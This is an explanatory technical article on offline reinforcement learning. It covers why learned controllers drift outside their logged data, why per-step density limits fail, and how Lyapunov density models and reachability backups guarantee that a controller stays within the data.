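# Lyapunov density models and reachability guarantees for staying within offline data

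## Learning a controller from fixed data, and what it means to stay within that data

A controller is a rule that chooses what a machine or process does next, such as how hard a robot's motors push or how much insulin a pump delivers. Engineers have traditionally derived such rules from equations for the system. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm instead learns the rule by trying actions and observing what follows. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the algorithm must produce a controller from a fixed log of past behaviour, with no further contact with the system. This is useful because, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, collecting new experience is expensive in robotics and education and dangerous in driving and healthcare.

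A fixed dataset covers only some of the situations a system can get into. A controller learned from it may work well in those situations and erratically in others, and because each action changes the next situation, the controller can itself take the system outside the data. Lyapunov density models, state-constrained offline reinforcement learning and reachability filters are among the methods meant to guarantee that this does not happen over a whole run. They share a few ideas from machine learning and control theory.

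### States, actions and the log

A standard test system in this field is the hopper, a simulated robot with a single leg. At each time step the hopper is in a *state* s, a list of numbers such as its position, joint angles and velocities. The controller applies an *action* a, here the torques at the joints. In the version that Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, used, the state has 12 numbers and the action has three. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state:

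s′ = f(s, a)

This form is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. Much of reinforcement learning instead allows the next state to be random, which makes it much harder to guarantee that a system will stay within a given region forever.

A *policy* is the controller, a map from states to actions or to probabilities over actions. A *reward* r(s,a) scores each step. For the hopper of Kang and colleagues, the reward is minus the distance between the robot and a target position, so the best possible score is zero. The usual aim is to maximise the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

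The log consists of transitions (s, a, r, s′). The *behaviour policy* is whatever chose the actions, which may be a person, an older controller or a mixture. For the hopper, Kang and colleagues used about 8.5 million transitions from expert controllers that hopped forwards, hopped backwards or stopped. To widen the coverage, they added random noise to the experts' actions, with a different strength on each run. Even so, most of the log shows the robot upright, and very little of it shows the robot halfway to the ground.

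### Why learned functions fail away from the data, and why optimizers find the failures

One way to use a log is to fit a dynamics model, a neural network that predicts s′ from s and a, and then plan with it. Training reduces the network's error on the logged transitions but does not constrain its predictions elsewhere, which depend on how the network extrapolates.

These errors can do more harm when a planner uses the predictions to choose actions. The planner compares many candidate action sequences and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, which may rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its reward. Suppose that 1,000 candidate plans are all truly worth 0, and that the model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The winning plan will then have a predicted worth of about 3.2 on average, all of it error.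 This effect, called *model exploitation*, requires only taking a maximum over imperfect estimates. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) shows a physical consequence, with the planner's choices making the hopper fall over when the limit on unfamiliar actions is too weak.

Many offline methods learn a *value function* instead of a dynamics model, or alongside one. The value Q(s,a) estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Training moves Q(s,a), at each logged transition, towards the target

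r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The next state s′ comes from the log, but the action a′ may not, because the maximum runs over every available action, including those nobody tried in s′. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) explains that the estimates for untried actions can be arbitrarily optimistic. The maximum selects the most optimistic of them, the target passes the error to (s,a), and later updates pass it on to the states that lead to s.

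*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports that logged actions had an average size of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 of the possible maximum. The actions that maximised the learned value function almost always sat at the edge of the permitted range, outside the region that the logged actions spanned. Layer normalisation, a common way to stabilise neural networks, did not remove the effect.

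The classic demonstration is older. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, gave the name *extrapolation error* to unrealistic values for unseen state-action pairs. They traced it to missing data, to biased estimates of random transitions from finite samples, and to a mismatch in training: the fit gives most weight to pairs that are common in the log, which may be pairs that the new policy rarely uses. They then trained DDPG, an algorithm that learns a value function together with a policy that maximises it, on three logs from a hopper:

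- a varied log of a million steps, from an agent acting with strong random noise;
- the growing log of a second DDPG agent, which learned from the same data at the same time;
- a million transitions from a trained expert.

In all three cases the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had produced the data. The shared log is the most telling case because both agents ran the same algorithm on identical transitions, yet a large gap appeared in every trial. On the expert's log, the offline agent soon began choosing actions that the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged. An agent that can act in the world corrects such mistakes by trying the overrated action and seeing the result. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that an offline agent gets no new data, so the error persists.

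*Distribution shift* is the difference between the states and actions a controller meets in use and those in its training data. It can begin with one unfamiliar action in a familiar state. An odd torque may leave the hopper tilted at an angle that is not in the log, and from there every action is unfamiliar. Most offline methods focus on the choice of action. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes pulling the policy towards data-supported actions as a common strategy. Conservative Q-learning, for example, lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data during training. Such methods make a bad step less likely, but they do not separately check where a series of acceptable steps leads.

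### Data density and support

A guarantee of staying within the data needs a definition of "within". Kang and colleagues start from the *data density* P(s,a), which measures how likely a state-action pair is under the distribution that produced the log. For a chosen level c > 0, a pair is *in-distribution at level c* if its density is at least c, and the set of all such pairs is

D_c = {(s,a) : P(s,a) ≥ c}

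Raising c shrinks the set. The *energy* E(s,a) = −log P(s,a) is often easier to work with. It is low for familiar pairs and high for unfamiliar ones, and a pair is in D_c exactly when its energy is at most −log c.

The *support* of the data is a looser notion. It includes every pair that can occur, or, for a finite log, every pair that does occur, however rarely. Many offline methods also consider actions one state at a time and accept any action that the behaviour policy took there with more than negligible probability. This can give a different result from using the joint density P(s,a), which is the density of the state multiplied by the density of the action in that state. Suppose the hopper tilts steeply in one logged step out of 100,000, and the experts nearly always respond with the same corrective push. The push is well supported in that state, but the state is so rare that the joint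 density is tiny, and a limit on P(s,a) would rule the pair out.

For continuous states, a density is probability per unit volume, so its value depends on the units. Measuring position in centimetres instead of metres divides every density by 100. A level such as c = 0.01 therefore means little by itself, and Kang and colleagues reported their thresholds as percentiles of the logged data. The true density is also unknown, so in practice another neural network has to estimate it from the same log, and that estimate can be wrong too.

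Kang and colleagues concede that being in-distribution does not guarantee that a learned model or policy is accurate, and even a perfect density would not change this. They adopt the condition because it is simple and widely used in earlier work. The connection between data density and accuracy can be made precise in a system with finitely many states and actions. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that standard statistical bounds limit the error of the estimated transition probabilities at a state-action pair to a constant divided by √n, with high probability, where n is the number of visits to that pair. Four times as many visits therefore halves the bound. If the finite system is also deterministic and the data are free of noise, a single visit reveals the next state exactly.

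The hopper's state, however, is continuous, so the log almost never contains the same state-action pair twice. A model's accuracy at a new point therefore depends on how smoothly the dynamics vary and how well the network fits them. Just before the foot touches the ground, a very small change in height can greatly change the next state, so a model may be inaccurate there no matter how many landings the log contains. A guarantee about density is thus a guarantee about accuracy only if we also assume that the learned functions have small errors wherever the data are dense.

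Staying within the data does not guarantee safety either. If the data contained many falls, falling would be in-distribution. For the hopper, density is a reasonable proxy for staying upright only because the experts in the data mostly stayed upright.

### The case against holding policies close to the data

Not all researchers accept that a learned policy should stay near its training data. Ni and colleagues question *explicit conservatism*, their term for deliberate pessimism about whatever the data do not cover. Many models of the world fit the same dataset but differ outside it. A conservative method looks for the policy that does best under the worst, or nearly the worst, of these models. The Bayesian alternative assigns probabilities to the models and maximises the average result across them. Its policy uses the history of the current run, so it can try something uncertain, observe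 the outcome and adjust.

A choice between two slot machines, or "arms", illustrates the argument. The log contains only pulls of the first arm, which pays out half the time. An ensemble of reward networks, trained separately on this data, disagrees about ten times as much about the second arm as about the first. A conservative agent that subtracts a large enough penalty for this disagreement will always pull the first arm, however good the second is. The Bayesian agent tries the unseen arm briefly and then commits to the better one. In tests over 100 pulls, the Bayesian agent earned slightly less than the conservative agent when the unseen arm was the worse one, and clearly more when the unseen arm was better.

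Dropping the penalty brings back the overestimated values that caused trouble for earlier methods. Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, addresses this by simulating much longer futures with the learned model. After H simulated steps, the training target is the sum of the H predicted rewards plus γ^H times the learned value of the final state. With γ = 0.99, that error-prone final value has a weight of 0.95 after five steps and less than 0.01 after 500. The estimate then depends more on the model, whose own errors can accumulate. NEUBAY therefore uses an ensemble of 100 models and ends a simulated run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the log.

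Across 33 benchmark datasets, the approach was competitive on the main locomotion tasks but scored below other methods on the rest. The table gives average normalised scores, where higher is better. For Adroit and AntMaze, it compares the approach with the best other method that also learns a dynamics model.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (hopper and other simulated robots) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
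| NeoRL locomotion (same robots, narrower data) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robotic manipulation) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (maze navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the best mean score so far on seven of the 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. Among datasets with middling behaviour, it did better when coverage was wider, ranking among the best methods on five of seven with moderate coverage but only three of 15 with narrow coverage. On one hopper dataset it scored 54.2, and restoring a penalty for uncertainty raised this to 105.8. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings per dataset by running the finished policy in the real environment. This is common practice on these benchmarks, and the competing methods were tuned the same way, but a user who has only logged data cannot do it.

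These results are evidence against treating pessimism as a universal rule. They are weaker evidence against the idea that learned models fail away from their data, because NEUBAY relies on that idea when it cuts off its imagined runs. Both long runs and a measure of where the model became unreliable were essential to its performance. NEUBAY does drop the penalty that keeps the final policy near the logged data.

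Whether that is wise seems to depend on the consequences of a mistake. A bad pull of a slot machine loses one payout and leaves the next choice unchanged, whereas a fall ends a hopper's run. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) limit their broader case against conservatism to policies that will keep improving through interaction, and grant that conservatism fits naturally with the safety requirements of high-stakes uses. The NEUBAY paper likewise suggests restoring the penalties where safety is critical. The guarantees of staying within the data are meant for such settings, where a controller has to work as delivered and may not get a second attempt.

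### Control Lyapunov functions and control-invariant sets

Control theory has long had tools for guaranteeing, without simulating every possible future, that a system's whole trajectory will stay within a given region. A *control-invariant set* is a set of states such that, from every state in it, some sequence of actions keeps the system in the set at all later times. The definition requires only that such actions exist, and a controller that chooses other actions can still take the system out of the set. A guarantee therefore also needs a way to find the right actions.

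A *control Lyapunov function* supplies both. It concerns an *equilibrium*, a state s_e in which some action holds the system still, so that f(s_e, a_e) = s_e. Kang and colleagues define it as a continuous function W of the state that grows without limit as the state moves far away in any direction, and that meets three conditions:

1. In every state s, some action a gives W(f(s,a)) ≤ W(s).
2. W(s) > 0 in every state other than the equilibrium.
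3. W(s_e) = 0.

Consider a ball rolling in a deep bowl with friction, where the available action is a sideways push. The state is the ball's position and velocity, and the equilibrium is the ball at rest at the bottom. Let W be the mechanical energy per kilogram, ½v² + gh, where v is the speed, h is the height above the bottom and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This energy is unrelated to the negative log density above. With no push, friction ensures that W never rises, so condition 1 holds. W is zero when the ball rests at the bottom and positive otherwise.

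The *sub-level set* of W at a number c is the set of all states in which W is at most c. Every such set is control-invariant. If a state s₀ has W(s₀) ≤ c, then by condition 1 some action leads to a state s₁ with W(s₁) ≤ W(s₀) ≤ c, so s₁ is also in the set. The same argument applies to s₁ and every later state. If the ball starts with W at most 2 joules per kilogram, the controller can keep it from ever climbing more than about 20 centimetres or moving faster than 2 metres per second. To do this, the controller only has to choose an action at each step that does not raise W, so it does not have to look far ahead.

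The proof uses only condition 1. The other two conditions, together with continuity and growth far from the equilibrium, ensure that a small c gives a small region around the equilibrium, so the ball can be kept as close to the bottom as desired.

Invariance depends on the available actions as much as on the states. Kang and colleagues give the example of a two-dimensional linear system that spirals outwards without control, so the only bounded region it can remain in is the origin. Under a standard feedback controller, the same system returns to the origin and its trajectories stay within a bounded region. If the controller may use only actions that are familiar from a log, the regions where the system can remain depend on which actions the log contains.

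Height alone would not work as W for the ball, because a ball at the bottom of the bowl may be moving fast and about to climb. Data density has the same weakness because it describes only where the system is now, not where it is heading. The Lyapunov density model of Kang and colleagues corrects for this, much as adding the speed term does for the ball.

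## Why a density limit on each step is not enough

The most direct way to keep a controller within its data is to forbid any action whose density is too low. Kang and colleagues analyse this rule for *model-predictive control* (MPC). An MPC planner uses a dynamics model to find the best sequence of H actions, executes only the first, and then plans again from the state it reaches. H is the *planning horizon*. The density limit becomes a constraint on the plan:

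choose a₁, …, a_H to maximise r(s₁,a₁) + … + r(s_H,a_H), subject to P(s_t,a_t) ≥ c for every t from 1 to H

Every state-action pair in such a plan belongs to D_c, but the constraint does not cover the state that the last action leads to. If no action there has a density of c or more, the controller must leave D_c on its next step. The states with at least one familiar action therefore need not form a control-invariant set.

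Kang and colleagues computed an example of this in their two-dimensional system, which spirals outwards and has data concentrated in a ring. One starting point lay inside the dense region, but every trajectory from it eventually left that region.

### A counterexample on the integers

Their proof that the rule can fail uses an even simpler system. States and actions are integers, the next state is s′ = s + a, and the agent starts at 0. The reward is a, so moving further right in a step earns more reward. The planner is given the exact dynamics and density, so estimation errors cannot explain the failure.

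The dataset is constructed for a particular horizon H, to make the density limit fail at that horizon. For H = 3, a player records many games of four actions each. In half of them, the player steps left three times and then stays at −3. In the other half, the player steps right three times and then, at 3, tries a random action between 0 and 12.

| State | Recorded actions | Density of each pair | Total |
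|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1, −2 | −1 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| −3 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 0, 1, 2 | +1 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 0, 1, …, 12 | 1/104 | 1/8 |

The totals add up to 1, and every other pair has density zero. Let the limit be c = 1/8, the strictest for which the planner can find any plan at the start. The run then goes as follows:

1. **At 0**, only two plans satisfy the limit, because the data never show the player turning round. Three steps right earn 3 and three steps left earn −3. The planner chooses right and executes the first step.
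2. **At 1**, a new three-action plan would have to include an action at state 3, where no density exceeds 1/104. No plan satisfies the limit any more. The only familiar action is +1, which is also what the old plan prescribes, and it leads to 2.
3. **At 2**, the situation is the same, and +1 leads to 3.
4. **At 3**, every action has a density at least 13 times below the limit. Stepping back has density zero, and actions 1 to 12 lead to states with no recorded actions at all. The best the agent can do is stay at 3, at a density of 1/104 per step.

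Each of the three moves satisfied the limit when the agent made it, but the first made a later violation unavoidable. The published proof skips from that first move to state 3, omitting the fact that the planning problem has no solution from state 1 onwards. The conclusion still holds because any other action at state 1 or 2 has density zero.

Going left would have been safe, because the agent can step left until it reaches −3 and then stay there for ever at a density of 1/8. (The paper's appendix misprints the condition for stepping left as s < H, which would carry the agent past −3 and out of the data; it should be s > −H.) Constraining the agent with a Lyapunov density model instead of the density rules out the first step to the right.

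The example shows that the agent must leave D_c, but not that a learned model would fail. State 3 is as common in the data as states 1 and 2, but its records are spread over 13 actions. The visit-count bound that Ni and colleagues cite permits an error √13, or about 3.6, times as large at each of those state-action pairs, though here a single noise-free record would be enough to learn the transition. However, 13 is an arbitrary choice, just large enough to bring the density below 0.01. With enough actions at state 3, the density can be arbitrarily low, and a finite log would contain no record of most of those actions.

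### Why a longer horizon only moves the trap

On this dataset, one more step of planning is enough. With H = 4, a plan that goes right must include an action at state 3, so only the leftward plan satisfies the limit. But H = 4 fails in the same way on a dataset whose corridors are one step longer, and for every horizon, Kang and colleagues' construction gives a dataset on which that horizon fails. A user would have to know how long the dead ends in the data are before choosing H.

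In a deterministic system with finitely many states, a long enough plan of familiar actions guarantees that the agent can keep taking familiar actions forever. If n states have a familiar action, a plan of n + 1 such actions must visit one of those states twice, and the agent can then repeat that loop. On the integer line above, n is 6, so a seven-step plan is sure to be enough. This argument doesn't give a horizon for the hopper, because its state is continuous.

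Control engineers have long known this problem as a loss of *recursive feasibility*, the property that a planner that finds an admissible plan now will also find one at the next step. The tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) gives a small example with a horizon of five, where the first five rounds of planning succeed but at the sixth no input keeps the state within its limits. The usual remedy is a *terminal constraint*, which requires each plan to end in a set already known to be control-invariant.

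Finding such a set is often difficult. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) write in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* that one established approach needs the whole set of permitted states to be control-invariant, which is very hard to ensure. A weaker version needs invariance only near the equilibrium, together with a long enough horizon. Dropping even this local invariance typically leads to very long horizons. Their own method gives extra weight to the last part of each plan and certifies a region from which the planner can always find a plan that meets the constraints. However, it assumes known dynamics and an equilibrium to steer towards, neither of which a log of past behaviour provides.

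There are also practical reasons to keep H small. According to Kang and colleagues, longer horizons take more computation, accumulate more model error and may increase variance. In 2022 they put typical horizons at 10 or 20 steps, about 1/150 of the full task's length. Horizons have not grown much for planners that use *world models*, which compress observations into a latent state and predict how it changes. *HaM-World* (2026) plans six steps ahead by default, and in its experiments the rival planner TD-MPC2 plans five steps ahead.

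Short plans can work poorly for distant targets even when predictions are perfect. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) gave a planner for simulated robot arms the real simulator in place of a learned model. Planning five steps ahead, it succeeded in 92% of trials when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was 20 steps away. With a learned model and distant goals, five-step plans with replanning succeeded 30% of the time, while plans that extended as far as the goal succeeded 47% of the time. The study measured progress towards a target, not density, but the difficulty is similar because a planner cannot distinguish between actions whose consequences differ only after its plan ends.

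NEUBAY, by Ni and colleagues, uses much longer simulated runs, routinely 64 to 512 steps. Runs this long depend on normalising the model's internal features. In one test without normalisation, the predicted states diverged after about ten steps. However, NEUBAY uses these runs to train a policy and does not repeat them before every action. Their uncertainty cut-off protects the training data but does not keep the real system away from unfamiliar states.

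### What a density limit does guarantee

Within the horizon, the density limit does give a guarantee, provided that the system and the learned functions are smooth enough. Kang and colleagues state it as Proposition C.8. Suppose that the learned energy E differs from −log P by at most ε_p everywhere. The proposition needs three further assumptions:

- The learned energy changes by at most L_p per unit of distance.
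- If two states are some distance apart and the same action is applied to both, the next states are at most L_f times that distance apart.
- The dynamics model's error at (s,a) is at most ε_f / P(s,a), so the model is accurate where data are dense.

Then, for a plan that satisfies the limit, the actions in it give

log P(s_t,a_t) ≥ log c − ε_p − (L_p ε_f e^{ε_p} / c)(1 + L_f + … + L_f^{t−1})  for t ≤ H

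and for t > H the lower bound is −∞.

The proof compares the states the model predicts with the states the system visits. Each step multiplies the existing gap by at most L_f and adds a prediction error of at most ε_f e^{ε_p} / c, which produces the sum in brackets. The first assumption then converts the gap between states into a gap in energy. If L_f is 1.2, the sum is about 26 after 10 steps and 187 after 20, so the guarantee can become very weak well before the horizon ends.

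A bound of −∞ means that nothing is guaranteed after step H, though the density need not fall to zero. Replanning extends the guarantee for another H steps each time the planner finds an admissible plan, but on the integer line it fails to find one after a single move. That example does not meet the smoothness assumptions, because its density drops to zero between neighbouring states. With a smooth energy and short steps, the density could not collapse all at once, but it could still decline a little at every step, and the proposition gives no lower bound on it after step H.

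### Penalties that a policy can outweigh

A planner cannot look ahead indefinitely, but a policy can instead be trained with a value function, which has no fixed horizon. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (Tumay, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GORMPO, a method that combines this with a penalty on low density. Its main application is weaning patients off a pump that supports the heart after cardiogenic shock, a condition in which the heart pumps too little blood. The data come from 379 patients, and each action sets the pump level for an hour.

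GORMPO trains its policy partly on short runs, usually of five steps, simulated with a learned dynamics model. At each step it subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

penalised reward = r − λu, where u = tanh(max(τ − log p(s′,a), 0))

Here s′ is the predicted next state, p is a learned density and τ is the threshold for familiar data. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty never exceeds λ. The density is evaluated at the next state paired with the action that led there. The penalty therefore accounts for the state one step ahead, but not for whether any familiar action is available in it. On the integer line, moving from 2 to 3 would incur no penalty, because the pair (3, +1) has a density of 1/8. The agent would incur its first penalty on the next action, when it is already in the trap.

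The policy can still learn to avoid the trap, because the value function passes later penalties back to earlier states, but a large enough reward outweighs them. Suppose actions on the integer line may range from −12 to 12. An agent that goes right and then takes action 12 forever receives a reward of 12 per step and a penalty of at most λ, so the penalised objective favours leaving the data for any λ below about 12. The penalty also distinguishes poorly between degrees of unfamiliarity. At one-twentieth of the threshold density, it has already reached 99.5% of its maximum.

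Tumay and colleagues prove two theorems about reward in GORMPO, but neither bounds the density at any particular step. The first shows that a policy's true return is at least its penalised return in the model, minus terms for errors in the dynamics, density and reward models. The second compares the learned policy with the best policy with a low total penalty.

In the theorems, λ also depends on an unknown constant C, which links the dynamics model's error to the density penalty. With the discount factor of 0.99 and medical rewards clipped between −2 and 2, λ is 198C. Tumay and colleagues instead chose λ by trial runs in a simulator and used values from 0.1 to 0.4 for the medical task. The theorems therefore cover those experiments only if C is no more than about 0.002.

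In the medical tests, which used a learned simulator of patients, no method was best on all three measures: patient stability, successful weaning and avoidance of abrupt changes. Each test lasted six hours, or about six decisions, which leaves little time for a long-run trap to appear.

The hopper is a harder test of looking ahead. On a dataset with part of the data removed, GORMPO scored at most 14.1 when built on MBPO, a basic model-based method that scored 4.8 alone. It scored 113.0 when built on MOBILE, which also penalises disagreement between dynamics models when it trains the value function and scored 95.2 alone. Tumay and colleagues attribute the failures with MBPO to small prediction errors that quickly push simulated runs out of the data, and to wrong predictions of when a run ends. The density penalty helped both methods, but it could not make up for the errors in MBPO's simulated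 runs.

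## The Lyapunov density model and what it guarantees

To rule out familiar steps that lead into traps, Kang and colleagues replace the energy with a function that takes the future into account. A *Lyapunov density model* (LDM) is a continuous function G(s,a) that meets two conditions at every state-action pair:

1. Some next action a′ gives G(s′,a′) ≤ G(s,a), where s′ = f(s,a) is the next state.
2. G(s,a) ≥ E(s,a), where E(s,a) = −log P(s,a) is the energy.

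The first condition extends the key condition for control Lyapunov functions from states to state-action pairs. The second relates the function to the data and replaces the requirement that the function be lowest at an equilibrium, so an LDM can describe a system that never comes to rest.

Where the density is zero, the energy is infinite, so G must be infinite too. The published definition allows only finite values, although many pairs in Kang and colleagues' integer-line example have zero density. Allowing infinite values causes no problem, because condition 1 holds automatically wherever G is infinite.

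### The guarantee and its proof

For a density level c, let G_c be the set of pairs with G(s,a) ≤ −log c. Kang and colleagues' main result, Theorem 5.3, is that G_c lies inside D_c and is *state-action control-invariant*. This means that from any pair in G_c, some sequence of later actions keeps every later pair in G_c. The proof takes three steps:

1. **Every pair in G_c is familiar.** If (s,a) is in G_c, condition 2 gives −log P(s,a) ≤ G(s,a) ≤ −log c, so P(s,a) ≥ c.
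2. **Some next pair is also in G_c.** If (s₀,a₀) is in G_c, condition 1 supplies an action a₁ with G(s₁,a₁) ≤ G(s₀,a₀) ≤ −log c.
3. **The argument repeats.** Step 2 applies equally to (s₁,a₁), then to (s₂,a₂), and so on forever. By step 1, every pair along the way has a density of at least c.

A controller that uses G therefore has to check only its current action. As Kang explains, the looking ahead is done just once, at an earlier stage.

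### The least restrictive model

Many functions meet the two conditions, and some are useless. Suppose the energy never exceeds 20. The constant function G = 20 is then an LDM, but its set G_c is empty for any c above e⁻²⁰. For every other c, G_c contains every pair, all of which already have density at least c. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) describes the general difficulty that a region may contain uncountably many invariant sets, and notes that methods often aim for one that is maximal in some sense.

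Kang and colleagues do the same. In a *maximal LDM*, each G_c is the largest state-action control-invariant set inside D_c. They give a formula for it:

G*(s₀,a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of max over t ≥ 0 of E(s_t,a_t)

Each possible future after the agent takes action a₀ in state s₀ has a peak energy, and G* is the lowest of these peaks. Equivalently, e^(−G*) is the highest density that the agent can stay at or above forever after taking that action.

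The maximal model gives the largest sets because its G_c contains every invariant set inside D_c. From any pair in such an invariant set, some future stays in the set, so the energy along that future never exceeds −log c. The minimum over all futures can be no higher, so G* ≤ −log c at that pair, and the pair belongs to G_c.

The constraint G* ≤ −log c is the least restrictive one that works, because it forbids only pairs from which every future breaks the density limit at some point. G* is called maximal because it allows the largest sets of pairs, although its value at each pair is the lowest of any LDM. For any other LDM G, following the actions given by condition 1 keeps the energy at or below the starting value of G, so G* cannot exceed G at the starting pair.

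Control theorists already called the largest invariant set within given limits the *viability kernel*. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) use the term in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors*, where the limits keep a physical system safe. Kang and colleagues take their limits from the training data instead.

### Computing the maximal model one step at a time

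The formula for G* involves infinitely many future actions, but it can be split into the present step and everything after it. The worst energy over the whole future is the larger of E(s₀,a₀) and the worst energy from time 1 onwards. Later actions cannot change E(s₀,a₀), so they only have to minimise the second part. That is the original problem again, starting from s₁. This gives the *LDM backup*:

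G(s,a) = max{E(s,a), min over a′ of G(s′,a′)}

The equation resembles the value-function update in reinforcement learning, except that it keeps the larger of two numbers instead of adding a reward to a future value. To solve it, Kang and colleagues start with G₀ = E and compute G₁ by substituting G₀ into the right-hand side, then G₂ from G₁, and so on. After k rounds, G_k(s,a) is the smallest maximum energy the agent can achieve over the present pair and the next k pairs.

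On the integer line, the densities 1/8, 1/104 and zero correspond to energies of log 8 ≈ 2.08, log 104 ≈ 4.64 and infinity. The backup gives:

| State and action | G₀ = E | G₁ | G₂ | G₃ and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps left from 0, −1 and −2; staying at −3 | log 8 | log 8 | log 8 | log 8 |
| 0, step right | log 8 | log 8 | log 8 | log 104 |
| 1, step right | log 8 | log 8 | log 104 | log 104 |
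| 2, step right | log 8 | log 104 | log 104 | log 104 |
| 3, stay | log 104 | log 104 | log 104 | log 104 |
| 3, any of the actions 1 to 12 | log 104 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

The low density at state 3 spreads back one state per round until it reaches the first step to the right. At c = 1/8, D_c contains seven pairs but G_c contains only the four in the top row. To keep the density at or above 1/8 forever, an agent at 0 must go left, for a total reward of −3 instead of the 3 it would earn by going right and stopping at 3. If the user accepts a density of 1/104, the agent may also go right, provided it then stays at 3. Actions 1 to 12 at state 3 remain forbidden at every positive level because they lead to states with no data.

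The iteration approaches G* from below, so stopping it early can make the agent appear safer than it is. After two rounds, for example, the step right from 0 still has the value log 8. A controller that used G₂ with c = 1/8 would therefore permit that step and enter the trap.

### When the calculation reaches the right answer

For a fixed pair, G_k never falls as k grows, because including another step cannot reduce the worst energy so far. It also cannot exceed G*, which covers the first k steps and all later ones, so G_k must converge if G* is finite. Kang and colleagues' proof then concludes that the limit is G*, but this step needs a further condition that they do not state.

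The gap appears if an agent can choose among corridors of every finite length, each running through familiar states and ending in unfamiliar ones. However large k is, some corridor is longer, so the starting choice has a low value under every G_k. But every corridor ends, so the choice has a high value under G*. *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (Bertsekas, 1972) constructs a one-dimensional system with the same gap. From some states, a controller can stay in the permitted region for any number of steps fixed in advance, but not forever.

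Bertsekas also found conditions that rule this out. For an LDM on continuous states and actions, it is enough that the dynamics are continuous and each D_c is closed and bounded. With discrete states and actions, no extra assumption is needed. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1/c pairs can have a probability of c or more, and any long enough path through these pairs must contain a loop, as in a finite system. The pairs along corridors of unlimited length therefore cannot all have a probability of c or more.

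The starting function also matters. The backup is not a *contraction*, an operation that brings any two functions closer together by at least a fixed factor. Applying a contraction repeatedly leads to its only solution from any starting function. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *λ-Reachability* (2026) note that closely related equations for physical safety lack this property.

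If the calculation on the integer line started with G₀ = 10 everywhere, the steps to the left would keep the value 10 forever, because each round would copy it from the next pair. The result would be a valid LDM, but it would guarantee a density of only e⁻¹⁰, about 0.00005, even though a guarantee of 1/8 is possible.

Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) proved the corresponding result for continuous-time safety calculations in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*. Starting from an overly optimistic function gives the exact answer, while starting from a pessimistic one gives a safe answer that may be too cautious. The energy is an optimistic start because it never exceeds G*. If a calculation settles on the wrong solution, the error is on the safe side, because any exact solution of the backup meets both LDM conditions and so cannot be lower than G*.

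Discounting the future is a common remedy. Kang and colleagues' discounted backup makes the solution unique by multiplying the next value by a factor γ below 1. But condition 1 then becomes γG(s′,a′) ≤ G(s,a), which lets a positive G rise by a factor of up to 1/γ at each step, so Theorem 5.3 no longer applies. With γ = 0.9 on the integer line, the first step right gets a value of 3.39 instead of 4.64. A limit of c = 1/30 would then permit that step, although it leads to a density of 1/104. *λ-Reachability* notes that the solution to its own discounted equation approaches the undiscounted solution as γ approaches 1.

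### How the data shape the invariant set

How much of D_c remains in G_c depends on whether the familiar actions can counter the system's natural motion. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with their outward-spiralling linear system, in which the action is a single number that pushes the state.

They computed the maximal LDM for different datasets from this system. In the first, the states were spread evenly over a bounded region and the actions were random with mean zero. In the second, the actions were centred on those of a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard feedback controller that steers the state back to the origin. At a high density level, the first dataset left only a very small invariant set near the origin, while the invariant set for the second covered most of the dense region.

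The reason is easy to check in one dimension. Let s′ = 1.1s + a, so that without control the state moves 10% further from 0 at each step. The recorded states evenly cover the range from −10 to 10, and c is set so that an action is familiar if it is within 0.1 of the average recorded action in that state.

- **Random actions with mean zero.** The agent can push by at most 0.1. At s = 1 this just cancels the outward drift, but beyond 1 the drift wins. The agent can remain only in states between −1 and 1, a tenth of the range.
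- **Actions from a stabilising controller.** If the average recorded action is −0.6s, every familiar action gives a next state within 0.1 of 0.5s. From the edge of the range, the agent moves to 5.1 or closer. It can therefore remain within the range from every recorded state.

D_c has the same area in both cases, but the invariant set covers ten times as many states in the second. Failure in the first case can also be slow. An agent that starts at 2 and always pushes inwards as hard as the limit allows leaves the recorded range only on the 24th step. A planner that checked the density of only the next 20 steps would not detect the problem at the start.

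Bertsekas showed that a controller can confine the state of a linear system to an ellipsoidal region if the system is stabilisable and the permitted controls are large enough. In an LDM, the actions familiar from the data correspond to the permitted controls. A system that is easy to control in principle may therefore have only a tiny invariant set if the data don't include the actions needed to control it.

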